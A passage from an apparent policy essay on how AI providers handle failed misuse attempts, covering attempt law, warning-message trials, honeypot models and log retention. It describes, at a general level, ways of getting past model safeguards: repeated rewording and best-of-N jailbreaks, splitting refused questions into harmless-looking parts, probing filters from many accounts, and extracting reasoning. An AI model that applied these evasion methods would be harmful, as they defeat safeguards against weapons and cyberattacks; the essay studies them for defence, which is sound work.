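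The user may try again, and more attempts make success more likely. Suppose each request for help with a nerve agent has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard. The account in Case C asked 300 times. If the requests were independent, the chance of at least one answer was 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The real figure could be lower, since rewordings of one ineffective trick may all fail for the same reason, or higher, since people learn from refusals.

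The user may also go elsewhere, but closing the account won't prevent that and may make it happen sooner. Warning someone outside the company might help, but it requires much stronger evidence than refusing a request does.

Finally, the user may have revealed a purpose, and a refusal doesn't change that purpose, just as the harmless powder didn't change Shivpuri's. The strength of this objection depends entirely on what the user wrote.

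One reply from defenders of the argument is that asking took the user no effort, whereas Shivpuri took delivery of a suitcase, kept its contents in his flat and carried a package to a railway station to hand over. That is a good reason to make little of a single request, but it applies less to 300 of them.

The other reply, that incompetent people are rarely dangerous, is less reassuring than it used to be. Someone who asks a public chatbot for a nerve agent in plain words probably doesn't know much about chemistry or avoiding attention. But people use these models to do things they couldn't do alone, so a user's incompetence offers protection only as long as the model doesn't help. Some of the users who worry providers are also competent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could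 support the development of biological weapons.

The argument works for an isolated refusal when nothing else in the conversation suggests a harmful purpose, but not when a user keeps asking for help with something that could kill many people.

### When the pocket is no longer empty

A hopeless request may become dangerous when a more capable model is released. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High" in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

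Suppose a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to break into a well-defended company on its own, and the model refused. By OpenAI's assessment, the attack would probably have failed even if the model had tried. If Astra refused the same request, its refusal would be the only thing preventing the attack.

The change in biology is less abrupt. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged it to be below the threshold for new ones. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for its previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A provider may therefore not know whether its model could have answered a request the model refused.

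Prevention gives providers a reason to review old failures when they release a more capable model. If a reviewer closed a case because the model couldn't have helped, leaving it closed is no longer justified on that basis once a new model could help. Criminal law gives no similar reason, because it judges an attempt by what the person believed at the time, and a more capable model doesn't change that.

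Providers also have good reasons to limit these reviews. Most people who asked a terrible question a year ago have forgotten it, and rereading their conversations intrudes on all of them to find a few. How long to keep such records is a separate question, but a provider shouldn't keep everything in case a future model proves more capable. A reasonable compromise would be to look again only when a new model crosses a threshold like OpenAI's, only at records in that field that the provider still has, and only where the user stated a harmful purpose or kept trying.

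The second look need not lead to a ban. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A toxicologist with an old, mistaken flag would lose some help but keep the account. That mistake is milder than a ban, but harder to notice and contest unless the provider tells the user about the restriction.

Providers can also learn from old failed attempts without examining the people who made them. OpenAI tests whether Astra resists jailbreaks its testers found in earlier periods. It could do the same with prompts from refused conversations, after removing names and personal details. A prompt that an old model refused might work on a new one, and the provider would want to know that before releasing it.

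### Decoys, bait and entrapment

A provider can also make an attempt fail without the user noticing. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a successful jailbreak tends to produce an answer that looks harmful but is useless. In its example, a request for malware produces advice to tap the left control key three times and then the right one. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a team of four AI agents that mislead an attacker over a long conversation, and measures how much of the attacker's resources this uses up.

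One clear advantage of a decoy over a refusal is that a user who believes it may stop looking, while a refused user knows to look elsewhere. But innocent users may believe it too. A nurse who asks which drugs are dangerous together knows to look it up if the model refuses, but if a filter mistakes her for a poisoner and the model gives her a convincing fake answer, she might act on it. Decoys could also make the provider's records less reliable, because automated judges in *Training with Honeypots* flagged the useless answer as harmful along with the usable one.

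Anthropic briefly planned something similar when it released Fable 5. One safeguard was meant to hinder people who used the model to develop rival frontier models, without telling them. Users objected strongly, and within two days the company replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to a less capable model, a change Anthropic recorded in the system card. Those users had far less at stake than the nurse, but they still wanted to know when a safeguard was hindering them.

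*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) goes further, proposing a "bait model" that gives vague, unusable answers and asks follow-up questions to get suspected attackers to reveal their intentions more explicitly. The paper suggests that the same questions would be helpful clarifications for an honest user. That may be true of a neutral question such as "What is this for?" It is less plausible if the bait has to be attractive to attackers, and attractiveness is one of the two qualities the paper's scoring system measures.

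Here the provider's deception begins to resemble entrapment. American courts accept entrapment as a defence if officials induced a crime that the person wasn't already disposed to commit. In Jacobson v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who ordered illegal material after government agents sent him letters for 26 months. The defence applies only against the state, so a user can't invoke it against a private company that closes an account. But the principle behind it applies to companies too, since it is unfair to tempt someone into an offence and then penalise them for it.

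Offering someone an opportunity to break a rule is different from pressuring them to do it. The Court of Appeals of New York describes a Missouri case in which men shot at a stuffed deer out of season, believing it was alive. The Missouri court let them off because shooting a stuffed deer was no crime, though under the modern rule they could be guilty of an attempt. The stuffed deer was only an opportunity to shoot. The men would have had a much better excuse if a game warden had sat beside them and urged them to do it.

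When a provider gives a useless answer as a decoy, the user has already made the request without any encouragement, and the provider learns nothing from the decoy that it couldn't have learned from the request. A bait model does encourage the user if, in a conversation about a poison, it asks "Would you like to know how to spread it?" A curious teenager might say yes, and the log would then show a user asking about ways to spread a poison. Before a provider uses such a conversation against anyone, a reviewer should strike out everything the bait suggested and judge what is left. If the evidence of a harmful purpose appears only after the bait, it shouldn't support a ban, let alone a report to the police.

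The same distinction applies to test accounts. A provider could set up an account that appears to have no safeguards, leave the password where only an intruder would find it, and watch who logs in. That would only offer an opportunity. But if the provider's staff posed as criminals and pressed the password on members of a hobbyist forum, they would mostly catch curious people.

### The hobbyist and the nerve agent

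The hobbyist in Case A tried a known jailbreak. The attempt might have succeeded on another model if the jailbreak still works on some, but it was closer to one that could never succeed if every provider fixed the weakness years ago. The difference hardly matters, because nothing suggests that the hobbyist had any use for the answer. Hasnas asks what the person would have done differently had they known the attempt would fail. The hobbyist might have tried a different trick or done something else that evening, but probably wouldn't have looked for the answer in a library.

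Case C is different because the account kept asking for help making the same terrible weapon. Whether any of its 300 requests could have succeeded depends on what information the model could provide without its safeguards. In Dlugash's trial, three medical experts could not establish whether Geller had been alive when Dlugash fired. A provider can often settle the equivalent question by putting the same requests to a copy of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting, and asking specialists whether the answers would have helped anyone make the weapon.

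If the answers would have helped, only the refusals stood in the way, and the provider should restrict the account at once and check whether any of its models answered a similar request. If the answers would have been useless, the case is less urgent, but the provider still has 300 signs that somebody wants a nerve agent. It should keep the account restricted and repeat the test before releasing a more capable model.

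## When a user stops

A user can abandon an attempt at misuse without being stopped by a safeguard. Similarly, a burglar who has started to force a window may change his mind and go home before getting inside, although nobody has seen him and he could easily have carried on. In many places he has already committed attempted burglary, but legal systems disagree about whether to punish him. An AI provider has less evidence than a court, because it usually sees only that the messages stopped.

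### Renunciation in law

Under section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code, a person who would otherwise be guilty of an attempt has a defence, called renunciation, if they abandoned the effort or prevented the crime in some other way. *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (Open Textbooks, 2015) quotes the Code's requirement that the circumstances show "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". The defendant has to raise the defence and offer some evidence for it.

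"Voluntary" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Under the Code's wording, which H2O reprints, a renunciation isn't voluntary if the person gave up even partly because of a new circumstance that made them more likely to be caught or made the crime harder to commit. The burglar has no defence if he leaves because a light came on upstairs or because the window turns out to be too strong. He might have one if he lost his nerve, since the risk of prison already existed when he set out. New York's version, in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*, depends on what the defendant believed, so a burglar who runs from a siren he only imagined has no defence.

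To renounce completely, the burglar must give up the crime, not just this evening's attempt. He has no defence if he plans to come back when the family is on holiday or to try the house next door. According to commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature, these requirements are mainly meant to ensure good faith. A burglar who flees when a light comes on still wants the silver and may well return for it.

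Section 24 of the German Criminal Code is more lenient. A person who voluntarily stops carrying out a crime, or prevents its completion, is not punished for the attempt. German courts don't require a noble motive, as long as the person could have gone on and freely chose not to. The exemption doesn't cover someone who believes the attempt has already failed, because that person has no attempt left to abandon. It also doesn't cover a crime completed along the way, so a man who stabs someone and then decides not to kill him can still be guilty of wounding.

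English law has no defence for someone who abandons an attempt. Once a person has done an act that is more than merely preparatory, a change of heart can only affect the sentence. The rule is less harsh because an attempt begins late in England. The man whom police arrested a yard from the post office he planned to rob could still have gone home without being guilty of attempted robbery. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt begins much earlier, so a defence for people who turn back is more necessary.

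A user breaks a provider's rule against trying to get round its safeguards even earlier, as soon as they send the prompt. Stopping afterwards can't undo the breach, but it can affect how the provider should respond.

### Why reward someone for stopping?

One reason for the defence is to give a person halfway through a crime something to gain by stopping. German writers have called this a golden bridge for the retreating offender. But few offenders know about the defence, and most who stop out of remorse would have stopped without it. The Model Penal Code also denies the defence to people who stop because of a new risk of being caught, though they seem most likely to respond to incentives. A provider can at least make the incentive known by telling users on screen that they will keep their account if they stop now.

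People who turn back may also deserve less blame, because they were less determined than those who carry on. But turning back doesn't undo what they had already done. A thief who returns the money has still stolen it, and courts usually respond with a lighter sentence, not an acquittal. This is a strong objection to a complete defence, but a weaker one to replacing a ban with a warning, since a provider that warns a user still acknowledges what the user did.

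The rationale closest to a provider's concerns is that someone who stops is less dangerous. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes the Code's drafters, who thought that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". A person who stops when nothing prevents them has shown that their disposition to commit the crime wasn't firm. But stopping once is weak evidence of what they will do next time. The rationale also fits the defence badly, because a burglar so frightened by a siren that he never tries again is as harmless as one who repented, yet the defence excludes him.

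A provider that cares about prevention can drop the requirement that stopping be voluntary. If a warning scares a user into giving up for good, it has worked, and the user's motives hardly matter. But the provider has good reason to keep requiring that the user give up completely, because a user who is waiting for a weaker model or has gone to a competitor is as dangerous as before.

### What stopping looks like in a log

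Users most often stop after a refusal. A court applying the Code might well deny that this was voluntary, since the refusal made the purpose harder to achieve, although a jailbreaker could reply that he expected refusals from the start. Under the German approach, the user would have given something up by leaving only if he thought another wording might work. Otherwise, the attempt had simply failed. The log doesn't record what he believed, and a user who repented looks the same in it as one who found the answer elsewhere. It would be wrong to read the silence as either repentance or plotting. Six months of ordinary use on the same account is some evidence that the episode is over, but six months without a login is no evidence either way.

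A user may instead change the request to something harmless. The provider often learns more from this than from any other way of stopping, because it can see what the user now wants. Suppose a man asks how to get into his former girlfriend's phone and, after a refusal, asks for help writing a message that requests his photographs back. He seems to have abandoned the crime and made an ordinary request. But jailbreakers also split forbidden requests into innocent-looking pieces, so a reviewer should check whether the later answers, taken together, would supply what the model refused. Help with the message wouldn't do that, but answers to a series of questions about how her phone resets its passwords would.

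Some users take back a message by writing that they were joking or didn't mean it. This is easy to type, and a person who did mean the message has at least as much reason to write it. A retraction deserves more weight if it comes before any warning, and if the user goes on to explain what was behind the message or accepts an offer of help. A user who retracts only after a notice mentioning the police may just be afraid of them. Even then, the retraction shouldn't count as evidence of guilt, because if it did, no user could safely withdraw a remark.

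Deleting the chat is even more ambiguous. It may mean that the user wants to destroy evidence, but people also delete chats because they are embarrassed, share a computer or like a tidy list. At most, deletion suggests that the user didn't want somebody to read the conversation, which doesn't show that they have dropped the plan.

Finally, the user may move to another account or another company's model. The Code denies the defence to people who transfer their efforts to a similar objective or victim, and a user who switches tools hasn't even changed the objective. A provider may spot the new account, though OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's, but it normally can't see a move to a competitor. The move also shows persistence but doesn't establish a harmful purpose, because a nurse who can't get an answer about overdoses from one model will sensibly ask another.

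### Warnings on a decoy website

Providers can't tell from logs what a user would have done without a refusal or a warning, but randomised experiments can show this, at least for groups of people. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether warnings would turn people away from "barely legal" pornography, which it used as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material.

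According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime-prevention programmes, the trial's researchers built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. The site carried fake advertisements for a pornography site. The researchers randomly sent visitors who clicked on one either straight to the pornography site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. Visitors who then pressed "enter" saw only a notice about routine maintenance. The men didn't know they were in an experiment.

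The study had 419 participants and tested four warnings. Two were about harm, one to the viewer, who might become aroused by children, and the other to the women shown. The other two were that police might trace the user's internet address, and that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Among men who saw no warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The warnings about tracing and illegality worked best, with odds of turning back 2.64 and 2.99 times as high, respectively, as in the unwarned group.

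Prichard and others then studied a more active kind of wrongdoing in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022). Their fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. One group saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and another saw the same warning with an animation of a man being arrested.

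A further trial compared threats with offers of help, and both worked (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*). The odds ratio was 5.02 for a deterrent message with a picture, 4.06 for a therapeutic message and 3.05 for a therapeutic message with a picture.

| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
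|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Image-swapping site, 2022 | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| Threats and offers of help, 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% |

These are large effects for a few lines of text, and the three trials agree, but some of the effect may come from the interruption itself. In the 2021 trial, warned visitors had to click through an extra screen to reach the entrance page, and a blank screen with a "continue" button might also have turned a few of them away. A control group that saw such a screen would have settled this. The groups were also small, mostly around a hundred men each, and the researchers measured only one click, so they couldn't tell whether someone who turned back looked elsewhere that evening.

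### Warnings on real websites

The reThink project tried warnings on people making real searches. From February 2021, Pornhub users in the United Kingdom saw a warning if they entered a search term associated with child sexual abuse material. From March 2022, a simple chatbot also told them that such material was illegal and pointed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results up to August 2023.

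In one year of data, about 2.2 million sessions included at least one warning, and almost 82% of those included only one. The evaluators call the sessions with a single warning the "desist" group. In the "persist" group of 5,637 sessions, users kept making searches that triggered warnings despite repeated warnings. The share of all searches that triggered a warning fell during the project.

The chatbot seems to have added to the effect of the written warning. In July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 0.101% of searches triggered a warning. The figure was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the evaluators had it switched off for about a month. But the wording of the warning had also changed twice that spring and summer, so the chatbot may not explain the whole difference.

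Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one for every 5,700 appearances. The evaluators traced at least 68 calls and chats to the project. Those contacts may have been very valuable to the people who made them, but any benefit from the project must come mostly from deterrence.

It is uncertain how much the warnings deterred users. The data don't include a period before the warnings began, and they track sessions, so one person could appear several times. The 82% is also weaker evidence than the label "desist" implies. Some search terms were ambiguous, and a user who typed one innocently would have seen one warning and never triggered another, just like someone the warning deterred. Scanlan and colleagues also note that users may have gone to other websites or the dark web.

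Offensive tweets are a much milder problem, but the experiment on them was far larger. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment in early 2021 that randomly divided 219,052 Twitter users into two groups. When someone in the treatment group was about to post a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, Twitter showed them a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

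They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the whole experiment, people in the treatment group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those in the control group, while their total number of replies didn't change significantly. Users became more likely to send a reply as written after repeated prompts. People who went on to write five or more offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else.

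The algorithm that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so a user who kept the insult but spelled it so that the algorithm missed it would have counted as an improvement. An AI provider would face the same problem if it judged a warning only by whether the user's next message set off the filter.

### Would warnings work on people using AI models?

Most of these experiments tested a warning that people could click past. A model that refuses has already stopped the request, so a provider needs to know whether adding a warning to the refusal makes another attempt less likely. That effect could be smaller than in the experiments, since some users would have given up after the refusal anyway.

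The effect could also be larger. Visitors to GetFit thought they were anonymous, while many users of AI models are logged into accounts with their email address and payment details. A notice that the company has recorded the attempt is more believable when the user is logged in under their own name.

The motives also differ. The Twitter prompt was for people who write in anger and regret it. Someone who types a threat after an argument may be in a similar state, but someone who has spent a month planning a poisoning is not. People who jailbreak models as a game might see a warning as a sign of success.

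The results suggest that an early, specific warning is worth trying, particularly for users who are curious or acting on impulse, but give little reason to expect it to stop a determined attacker. A provider could measure the effect on its own service by randomly choosing which refused users also receive a warning, then having people count further attempts in each group over several months. It should exclude the most serious subjects, where withholding a useful warning for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend.

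### OpenAI's two rules on child sexual abuse material

OpenAI bans anyone who attempts to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025). A user whose request is refused therefore faces the same consequences as one who succeeds. OpenAI also bans users who try to get the model to write stories that put minors in sexual situations, but it reports them only if apparent abuse material is involved.

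On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a gentler design for ChatGPT, which now interrupts attempts to find abusive material with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. Scanlan, who had worked on the reThink evaluation, was among the outside experts who contributed.

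The warning does not seem to have replaced the immediate ban. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, describes the new measures as building on the company's ongoing work to detect, block and report abuse, and links to the 2025 page. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises outside developers both to show warnings to people who attempt such behaviour and to consider permanently banning accounts used to attempt violations.

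The rules therefore appear to apply side by side, with an uncertain boundary between them.

| What the user does | September 2025 rule | November 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads abuse material | Ban and report | No sign that a warning replaces this |
| Asks the model to generate it | Ban and report | Unclear whether a warning can come first |
| Asks for help finding it | Unclear, since the rule covers "requests" without defining them | Warning, offer of help and 24-hour pause |
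| Asks for fiction that sexualises minors | Ban, with a report if apparent abuse material is involved | Unclear whether a warning can come first |

The most natural reading is that warnings are for people who look for material, while the ban and report still apply to people who upload it or try to make it. Newsroom America's phrase "attempts to find abusive material" supports this. But Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes the trigger as prompts "seeking material that sexualizes children", which would also cover asking the model to produce an image. Whatever OpenAI's rules are, US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

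OpenAI should state more plainly which conduct leads to a warning and which leads to an immediate report, because this affects whether the warnings can work. A user who has just read an offer of confidential help will want to know whether the company has already reported them. If some warned users later learn that it had, others will treat the offer as a trap. The clearest arrangement would be to warn only users whose conduct doesn't lead to an immediate report, and to tell them so on the warning screen.

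The 2026 design applies the evidence on stopping well for the conduct it covers. The user learns at once that continuing will bring a heavier penalty, and still has an account to lose. The 24-hour pause also keeps the user from repeatedly rewording the request in one sitting, which a warning alone would not do.

### Should a warning expire?

If a provider responds more harshly to repeated attempts, it has to decide how long an earlier attempt counts. Without a limit, a student who tried a jailbreak in 2026 and a silly one in 2031 would be a repeat offender, and would be under suspicion for longer than some people are for crimes.

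The best argument for letting a mark on a user's record expire is that a year of normal use without another attempt is fairly good evidence that the user isn't a threat. A retraction is easy to fake, and silence is ambiguous. Expiry also preserves the incentive to behave, because a user has less to gain from good behavior if the mark is permanent.

Someone could wait for a warning to lapse and then try again. The Model Penal Code doesn't allow the defence for this kind of postponement. But if a warning lasts a year, this person gets only one attempt a year, which is too slow for most plans. A greater problem is that the warning could lapse while the account was unused. A provider should count only periods in which the person used the service, since an attacker who spent the year using a competitor's model has given the provider no evidence of having stopped.

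How long a warning counts should also depend on the subject. A few months seems long enough for trying to trick a model into telling filthy jokes, while a request for help with a nerve agent could reasonably count for years. Once a warning expires, it should no longer make later penalties harsher, even if the provider has another reason to keep the record.

### Does a free first attempt invite probing?

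One objection to leniency is that it mainly helps attackers. If a provider only warns people after a first attempt, everyone gets one try with little consequence. Attackers may use it to learn which wordings set off the filter, then open another account to test another wording.

The objection is partly right. As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker can open 50 accounts, each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, and the provider notices every failure. If the provider bans each account after one failure, the attacker gets 50 tries and a 4.9% chance of at least one success. Warning after the first failure and banning after the second raises this to 100 tries and a 9.5% chance.

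So the warning roughly doubles the risk from this attacker, but an immediate ban still leaves half of that risk. Making new accounts harder to open, or linking the 50 accounts to one another, would reduce it more than banning each account slightly sooner. Such attackers are also rare. Most people who get a warning after a first attempt are more like the hobbyist in Case A, and an immediate ban would take away an account they use for work because they were curious one evening.

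Whether the extra risk is acceptable depends on what the user could get by succeeding. A provider can accept a doubled chance that someone gets obscene jokes, but not even a small increase in the chance that someone gets help making a nerve agent. For a threat that severe, the provider should restrict the account after the first serious attempt, at least until a person has read the conversation. In other cases, it can make probing less useful by keeping its warnings general. A warning can name the rule that the user seems to have broken without revealing which words triggered the filter.

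### The novelist and the school

The novelist in Case B reworded a refused request twice. The reviewer should compare the three versions rather than count each rewording as a repeat offence, because the prompt on Twitter was an invitation to reword. If the second version drops the dose and the third asks only how the victim's sister would notice that something was wrong, the novelist has moved away from the dangerous part of the request, and the provider has no reason to issue a warning.

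If all three versions of the request ask for the dose and the user then stops, the stopping is not evidence of good or bad intent. The novelist may have decided to leave the dose out or to ask a pharmacist. If the refusals offered help with the scene but not the method, the provider could treat a later request for the method as a repetition. That would be harder to justify if the provider had never explained what it wouldn't help with.

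In Case D, the user described attacking a named school and wrote an hour later that they didn't mean it. The defence of renunciation doesn't strictly apply, since the user had done nothing that a court would call an attempt. But the retraction still bears on how dangerous the user is. It counts for more if they came back unprompted, and less if they had just seen a warning that the company might contact the police. What they write afterwards matters more than what prompted the retraction. If they explain that they had been humiliated in class that morning and talk about what to do tomorrow, a reviewer has something to assess. But they haven't retracted the threat if they write "just kidding" and then ask when the school locks its doors.

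The provider shouldn't close the case just because the user retracted the statement, since a user who meant it could have written the same retraction. A human reviewer should still read the rest of the account as promptly as they would have without the retraction. If the reviewer finds no sign of a plan, the provider can leave the account open, point the user to someone they can talk to, and check whether the subject comes up again.

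## Keeping records of failed attempts

A provider can tell that a user has returned to a subject only if it kept some record of the first time, which might be the whole conversation or just a number. Keeping more helps the provider learn about attacks, but it also means holding more information about people who meant no harm. Anthropic and some of its largest business customers came into conflict over this trade-off in the summer of 2026.

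### Counting refusals

A filter that judges each request separately treats the last of Case C's 300 requests for help with a nerve agent exactly like the first. But at a 0.1% chance of success per try, 300 tries already give about a 26% chance of at least one answer. For *n* independent tries that each succeed with probability *q*, the general formula is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

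With a weaker safeguard that lets through 0.5% of tries, the chance that at least one of 300 tries gets through is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. After 20 tries the chance is only 9.5%, so a provider that restricts the account at that point prevents most of the risk.

To do this, the provider only has to keep a count of refusals on serious subjects for each account, not the text. But an attacker who makes 20 tries from each of 15 accounts again has a 78% chance of success, unless the provider can link the accounts through their owner or the wording of the prompts, which requires more data.

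Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. Anthropic argues that it can detect such attacks, and larger ones such as espionage campaigns, only by storing requests for a while and analysing them together.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

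Other attackers avoid asking for anything obviously forbidden. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions may point to a cyberattack.

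In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how well defences cope with this. They wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-guarded models refused. They then had a weak model split the biology questions into innocent-looking parts, put those to a strong model and combine the answers. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions when asked directly, but 48% of the parts. The combined answers were right about half the time, but the questions were multiple choice, so guessing would have got some right.

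A standard filter that examined one part at a time scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried a defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asks a model to judge them together. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model that they had already trained on such attacks. Attackers could still hide among harmless requests, which made the defence raise many more false alarms.

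These results support keeping some memory of each user, though the users were simulated and the defence assumed that the provider could trace every request to the right person. They also suggest that failures matter even when an attack succeeds overall, since GPT-5 failed to answer about half of the parts and a refused part may be the first visible sign of the attack. The defence didn't need a complete archive, since it chose at most 30 prompts from histories of up to 400.

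### What providers have learned from failures

Google's Threat Intelligence Group described some unsuccessful attacks in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), a report on how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Google's Gemini models. The jailbreaks it observed took little effort, as users mostly copied public prompts and added a short instruction, such as a request for malware. One state-backed group used a public jailbreak to ask for a program that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the attackers abandoned the session. Google wrote that it uses what it learns from such cases to improve its safeguards.

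The wording in the record of that session shows which public jailbreaks attackers rely on, so the provider can test its models against them. The request also shows what the group wanted, which could help the people who defend websites. Because monitors mostly catch what models already refuse, analysts are most likely to read about the clumsy attempts, so a provider shouldn't conclude from this record that state hackers are lazy.

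In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its private reasoning, apparently to train a rival model on it. Google detected the campaign while it was under way and took steps to protect the reasoning. Idle curiosity might explain one such prompt but is very unlikely to explain 100,000.

OpenAI's threat report from the same month shows that a refusal may not end an attempt at misuse. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. A few weeks later the user came back for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account. Its investigators would have had much more trouble understanding the second request without a record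 of the first.

Some attacks fail because of the model's limits. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing login details that didn't work, a mistake a more capable model might not have made. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection.

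Anthropic's more recent *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes months of attempted misuse, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it involving stolen customer credentials. A thief's requests may look normal one at a time, so the company detects them by comparing them with the account's usual activity. This requires records of harmless use as well as of failed attacks.

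### Text, scores, fingerprints and names

Each of these lessons depended on a different part of the record, and a provider can keep one part without the others.

The full text of a conversation is the most useful record, because a reviewer can use it to distinguish a novelist writing about a poisoning from someone planning one, and a user can use it to contest a mistake. It also reveals the most about the user. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and a flagged conversation may contain all of these along with the sentence that set off the filter.

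A score is a number from a classifier, perhaps with a category, such as "chemical weapons, 0.93". A provider can count scores to notice repeated attempts. But if someone disputes a score after the provider has deleted the text, nobody can check it. A nurse who asked about overdoses may be worse off with an unexplained 0.93 on her record than if the provider had kept her question.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from the prompt, which lets the provider recognise the prompt again without storing the words. A simple fingerprint changes completely if the attacker alters one letter. Providers can use fingerprints that stay similar when the wording is similar, but someone who obtains them may be able to reconstruct part of the prompt.

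An account, email address or payment details can connect the record to a person. Without such details, a provider can still fix a weakness or study a trend, but it can't restrict the user or notice that the same person has returned.

For the hobbyist in Case A, the provider probably needs to keep only the jailbreak's fingerprint. For Case C, it needs to keep the text and the account together, at least until a reviewer has read the requests, because it may have to restrict the sender.

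### How long they keep them

Providers' published retention periods vary by product, and most providers make an exception for material their systems flag. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default when software developers connect directly to its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people.

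Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for data from the company's most capable models. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it has an open safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. The table also includes retention periods for consumer services and Google's developer service, taken from terms the companies published in 2025.

| Service | Usual period | Exceptions |
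|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developers | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal or protective reasons |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation or under a legal duty |
| ChatGPT, consumers (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Claude, consumers (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their safety scores up to 7 |
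| Gemini app (2025) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Gemini, developers (2025) | 55 days | Longer if the law requires it |

For failed attempts, the exceptions to the usual retention periods matter more than the periods do. If most flags concern requests that the model refused, records of failed attempts are among the most likely to be kept past the normal limit, and false positives will be kept with them. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic can also keep the score for up to five years after deleting the text, which leaves an accusation against the user that nobody can check.

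### The 2026 dispute over zero retention

Before 2026, many businesses had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider processed their prompts without storing them. Automated filters still examined each request as it came in. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it ended that arrangement for these models and required 30 days of storage. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

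By default, the company's staff could not read the stored data. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and each viewing was recorded in a log they could not alter. Many customers still objected. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they had to notify their own customers and rework contracts to add Anthropic as a company trusted with their data. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have rules about who may see confidential material. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

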